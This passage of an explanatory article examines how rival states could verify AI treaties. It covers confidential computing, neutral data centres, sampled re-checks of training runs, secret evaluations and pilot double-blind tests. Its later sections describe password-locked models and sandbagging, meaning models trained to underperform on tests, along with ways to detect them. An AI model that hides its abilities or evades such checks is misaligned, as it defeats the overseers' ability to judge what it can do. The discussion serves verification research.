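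Sensors offer another way to find work missing from the Prover's declarations. Trusted chips would repeat some of the declared jobs to check that the declarations were accurate. The Verifier would then add up the computing that all the declared jobs required and compare the total with an estimate from the power meters. If the meters implied 100 units of work and the declarations accounted for only 90, the Prover would have to explain the other 10. Unlike a perimeter, this check could expose a hidden job even if its results never left the building.

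For all this redundancy, Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress.

### What exists in 2026 and what research is missing

Confidential computing is the most mature part of the scheme, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. Nvidia claims that large groups of Blackwell chips can run in this mode at close to normal speed, but Harack and colleagues did not examine the slowdown in depth and call for further work on it. Harack would trust confidential computing with commercial models but not with state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a great power. He wrote in April 2026 that if such a power tried hard to break it, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them".

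The position is reasonable as long as the two uses stay separate. A company that cheats on a commercial standard risks its reputation and has limited means to attack a chip. A state that suspects a rival of building a decisive weapon has a much stronger motive to attack and far greater means. The report's first research request here is therefore for work on how well confidential computing resists extremely sophisticated attacks. It also recommends paying outsiders to find flaws in openly developed verification systems, since even a great power's engineers may miss something.

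The second request is for hardware that makes commitments about network traffic, and engineers have started to build it. Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated their gateway in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link. However, they cite production software that processes 37 gigabits a second on one ordinary server. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats the computations to check them.

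Even a working pilot would leave much to do. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether the connections between chips would still work after losing the light that a splitter diverts, and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's own status report records significant progress on algorithms but rates the systems' physical security, and assurance that taps are correctly installed, as "not on track". Lucid plans a testbed to find out which combinations of evidence survive attack, and at what cost.

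The third request is about how far inspectors can verify a finished chip, and whether rivals could manufacture chips together in either older or leading factories. Harack returned to this in April 2026 as a co-author of *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors reviewed the known defences against sabotage from design to fabrication and found that no single one is sufficient. They recommend combining several and reserving the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral authorities could carry out these checks, using methods that let manufacturers share the necessary data without revealing trade secrets.

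## Checking the record without exposing secrets

After a training run, the Prover holds a log of what its chips did, and the Verifier holds only hashes of that log. Someone still has to check the log itself against the rules. Doing this on the Verifier's computers would expose the Prover's model, and doing it on the Prover's computers would expose the Verifier's tests. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that could process both sides' secrets without revealing them to the other side.

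### The neutral data centre

A third country or an international institution would run the building. Both sides would inspect and monitor the hardware, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Harack and colleagues think the best host would be a state not closely aligned with either side. They expect the host to gain little power from the role, and even less if there were several centres in different countries. A host could still seize the site by force, so each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy all the memory in it. A Prover that expected to fail a check could abuse that right, but the Verifier would still have the commitments and could demand a new check elsewhere.

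Construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start now, but nobody has publicly shown how to make one secure enough. In 2025 Harack and colleagues knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. A centre that only runs checks could be cut off from outside networks, but this would make it harder for the two sides to monitor the machines inside. The researchers call for a roadmap to a neutral data centre that could handle politically sensitive work, and they consider its feasibility a crucial question for the whole field.

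States could also train and run models in neutral data centres. The files could be checked there without being moved, and a state that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there. Rivals could move chips in gradually and in step with each other, so that each would have more to lose by leaving.

### One training run, from arrival to deletion

Suppose a state finishes training a model in June, under rules that limit computation and ban data about biological weapons. Its commitments cover the training plan, which consists of the data, code and settings, including the model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They also cover the versions of the model that the state saved during training.

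In September the state sends the encrypted files to the neutral centre. The decryption keys travel separately, each locked so that only the machine doing the check can use it. The machine opens the files in protected memory and checks them against the commitments.

The machine must then establish that these files produced the model. Harack and colleagues build on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which the checker repeats parts of the training. Starting from one saved version of the model and the data used next, the machine should reproduce the next saved version, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the Verifier would choose a sample. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the state secretly used other data in 50 of them. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of the 50 about 95 per cent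 of the time, and repeating those 60 stretches would take 6 per cent of the original computation. If the state had cheated in only one stretch, a sample of the same size would include it only 6 per cent of the time.

The Verifier also needs to check the starting weights, because a state could secretly train a model on forbidden data, then declare a "new" run that begins from that model and uses only harmless data. To prevent this, the rules could require new models to start from random numbers whose source the Verifier can check.

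Next, the machine applies the Verifier's tests. Both sides have read the testing program, but the Verifier's questions arrive encrypted and the Prover never sees them. The program might search the training data for banned material, add up the operations and question the finished model. It then gives both sides the agreed result, which may be only whether the model complies, and the machine deletes the rest in a way that both can confirm.

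Enforced encryption with two keys, described earlier, protects the model on its way between sites. Each file *m* leaves the Prover's data centre as

*c* = *E*ᵥ(*E*ₚ(*m*)),

where *E*ₚ encrypts with the Prover's key and *E*ᵥ with the Verifier's. The Verifier can remove only the outer layer, and the Prover can't reach the inner one without the Verifier's key. A neutral party could hold a third key. A thief might still store the file and wait for a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Harack and colleagues note that newer methods should resist this, but that the most common ones in 2025 did not.

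### Secret tests, and tests of the tests

Harack gives two reasons for hiding the Verifier's questions. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a Prover who knew the questions could train its model to pass them. Test questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside evaluators protect the evaluators' own secrets especially badly.

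A secret test could also be used for spying. The Verifier might ask whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and a single yes or no would reveal a weakness, so the Prover has reason to check the tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that outsiders could publish programs for examining private tests. Alternatively, the Verifier could commit to a test before the Prover reveals how it will examine that test. The Prover can use each method of examination only once, because the Verifier can prepare for it after seeing it.

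This leads to a regress, since somebody must also check the programs that check the tests, and Harack and his co-authors do not claim to have solved it. In their scheme the Prover can always refuse a test, but refusing one that looks reasonable will look like an admission of guilt.

### Human assessors and zero-knowledge proofs

If software gives an ambiguous answer, or there is no good test for a rule yet, the two sides could let a human assessor look at part of the data inside the neutral centre. The assessor would report only a judgement of compliance, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Microsoft and Huawei have allowed something similar by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

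Human assessors would be most useful for checking small items, such as the rules a state has set for a deployed model. A training dataset is so large that an assessor would mostly be reading the output of the same software. Assessors also can't be made to forget what they see, so Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards, or having them live for years in isolated places. They think isolation would be unworkable in most cases but might be worth it to save an important agreement from collapse.

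A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for an assessor. It is a mathematical proof that a statement about hidden data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The Verifier can check it on its own computer without trusting the machine that produced it, which would avoid many of the doubts about chips and secret keys. But Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that the method required an enormous amount of computation and was impractical at scale. They also doubted that it could answer every question that might arise under a treaty. They write that such proofs could replace much of their design if the computation required fell dramatically. The Verifier would still need a complete record of the chips' work, because proving that one computation was correct doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else.

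### What the checks could prove about training

With the full record, the Verifier could learn whether the training data included banned material, whether the code followed the rules, how much computation the run used and how the model performed on tests. Finding no banned material would offer only limited reassurance, because a model might still derive dangerous methods from ordinary published science.

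The code is probably the most sensitive part of the record, since it contains the Prover's own discoveries. A state could also use it to cheat, by writing training code that makes a model perform poorly unless the user enters a password. The model would look harmless in tests run without it. The Verifier therefore has good reason to inspect the code, but a program that checked for a particular technique would also reveal to the Verifier how its rival builds models.

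The two sides also have to decide when to check. If they check the training plan first, they can keep the chips locked until it passes. Checks during training could stop a run as soon as a dangerous ability appeared, but they would have to be quick and automatic, and they might place the Verifier's secret questions on the Prover's machines. A check afterwards can be the most thorough, but by then a forbidden model may already exist. Harack and colleagues point out that a Prover may want to delay the check for its own security, and that states could shorten the delay as they came to trust the system.

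A model that passes can still be changed later. Fine-tuning takes little computation, so the Verifier would need to know where every copy was. That is possible if a few secure sites hold them all, but not once a developer has published the model.

### Accounting for the computing power

The record can also show how much work is missing from it. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this speed on average. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

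20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the checks account for 5.6 × 10²⁵ of these, about 10 per cent of the work is unexplained, or nine days' work by the whole site.

The result depends heavily on the 40 per cent figure. If the chips achieved 50 per cent instead, they performed 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and 28 per cent of those, or about 25 days' work, are unexplained. A cautious Verifier might assume that the chips always ran at full speed, but then 64 per cent would be unexplained even if the Prover were honest.

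The Verifier therefore needs a separate estimate of how heavily the chips were used. Repeating some jobs on the same kind of chip would show what speed is realistic, and total electricity use would help show when the chips were idle. Even with a good estimate, a gap of a few per cent could be an error or a small secret project. An account like this is better at limiting the size of a hidden project than at proving that there isn't one.

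### What they could prove about deployment

For a model in use, the Prover would first declare which model it will run, on which hardware, for which users and on which topics. Its data centre would commit to a record of each exchange. The Verifier would then choose some exchanges at random, and the neutral centre would run the declared model again on the same inputs with the same random numbers. If the answers match, the declared model produced them. Harack thinks customers could also benefit, because they could learn exactly which model they were dealing with.

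Random checks work well for a rule such as "run only approved models", because large-scale violations would affect many exchanges. They are much weaker against rare misuse. Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of use might help someone make a biological weapon, so the Verifier would have to examine a large share of exchanges. Software could screen every answer before the user receives it, but this would slow the service and could expose the tests to the Prover.

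Even the text of an exchange may not show whether it broke a rule. A security engineer and a criminal could use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in the same program. A rule that allowed only the engineer's request would depend on checking who was asking.

The scheme could also reassure customers about their data, though less completely than Harack suggests. He describes services that can prove they are unable to keep any customer data, but somebody has to store the exchanges if a Verifier is to check them later. The operator could instead prove that the only copy is in a log encrypted with both sides' keys, which neither side can read alone.

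Harack also suggests that a state could show that its civilian computing power serves civilian ends. Software could check which models ran and which registered customers used them. But the scheme can apply only rules that a program can check from digital records, and a program that plans lorry routes may do the same calculations for a supermarket and an army. It therefore seems much easier to prove who used the chips than what they used the results for.

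### From a five-row test to a commercial model

Engineers have tested one step of this procedure, running a secret test on a secret model. The non-profit OpenMined ran the first pilot with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the institute approved a program and sent their files to an Nvidia H100 chip running confidential computing on Microsoft's cloud. The files were public. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests.

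The exercise took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time on a call, preparing and approving the computation. The evaluators could see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues left that problem to future work, along with the use of many chips at once, where the timing of messages between chips might leak secrets.

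The 2024 pilot doesn't support Harack's April 2026 claim that this approach "could be applied at scale today". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the central milestone, which was for two organisations to protect material that was actually confidential.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested a Google Gemini model on a single chip in August 2026 without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute whose staff include Miles Brundage, one of Harack's co-authors. AVERI drew its questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

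The method includes a way to check code that its owner wants to hide. The owner blacks out the sensitive parts, and software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But Trask, Messing and colleagues report that Gemini relied on too many of Google's own components for this to work fully, so nobody outside Google could check all the code. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Google also owned the cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

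These compromises may be reasonable between a company and a friendly evaluator, but rival states could not accept them. Trask, Messing and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. China would hardly assume that about two American companies in an agreement with the United States. The test also covered only a finished model. It involved no training record to compare with earlier commitments, no neutral site and no hostile state trying to break in. It does show that two organisations can test a commercial model while each keeps its main secret from the other, which nobody had shown when Harack's report came out. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to move on to clusters of chips, and say that legal agreements and code review now delay the work more than computing speed does.

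### Whether good tests would be enough

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe were sceptical that states could verify AI without giving up too many secrets. Harack and colleagues reply that earlier work of this kind did not consider privacy-preserving computation. This reply is good for digital records, which software can check and then delete. It is weaker for the rest of the scheme, which still needs inspectors, sensors and a building that both sides trust with their secrets. The doubt is reasonable until someone shows that such a building can be secure.

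Even a perfectly secure centre can prove only that a test was run and what the result was, not that the test was good. Users often discover new abilities in a model months after its release, so Harack and colleagues treat a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do. A state could also try to deceive the Verifier by training its model to underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

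Two methods could help detect this, though neither is reliable yet. The Verifier could fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities, unless the Prover had built the model to resist fine-tuning. The neutral centre could also use the Prover's secret code to train several small models on known data, and estimate from them how capable the large one should be. If the large model did much worse than expected, the Verifier would have reason to be suspicious.

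Another way would be to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Harack suggests that developers could show that their models do not lie in it. This helps only if the model writes down the reasoning behind its answer. Otherwise, even a complete and authentic transcript might not reveal why the model acted as it did.

Harack and colleagues call for better tests of models. They also want better tests of training data, code and exchanges with users, which have received less attention. They advise states to start developing their own tests now and to keep some of the contents secret. They also want open projects to publish tests that anyone can use to check the private ones.

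The scheme has a gap when AI agents use tools outside the monitored data centre, and better tests would not close it. Suppose an agent sends a file to a website and receives an answer. A recorder could save both, and the neutral centre could repeat the agent's side of the exchange. But the Verifier would not know what the website's computers did with the file, and those computers might be running the forbidden part of the job. States could require agents to use only tools inside the monitored data centre, but that would rule out much of what people now use agents for.
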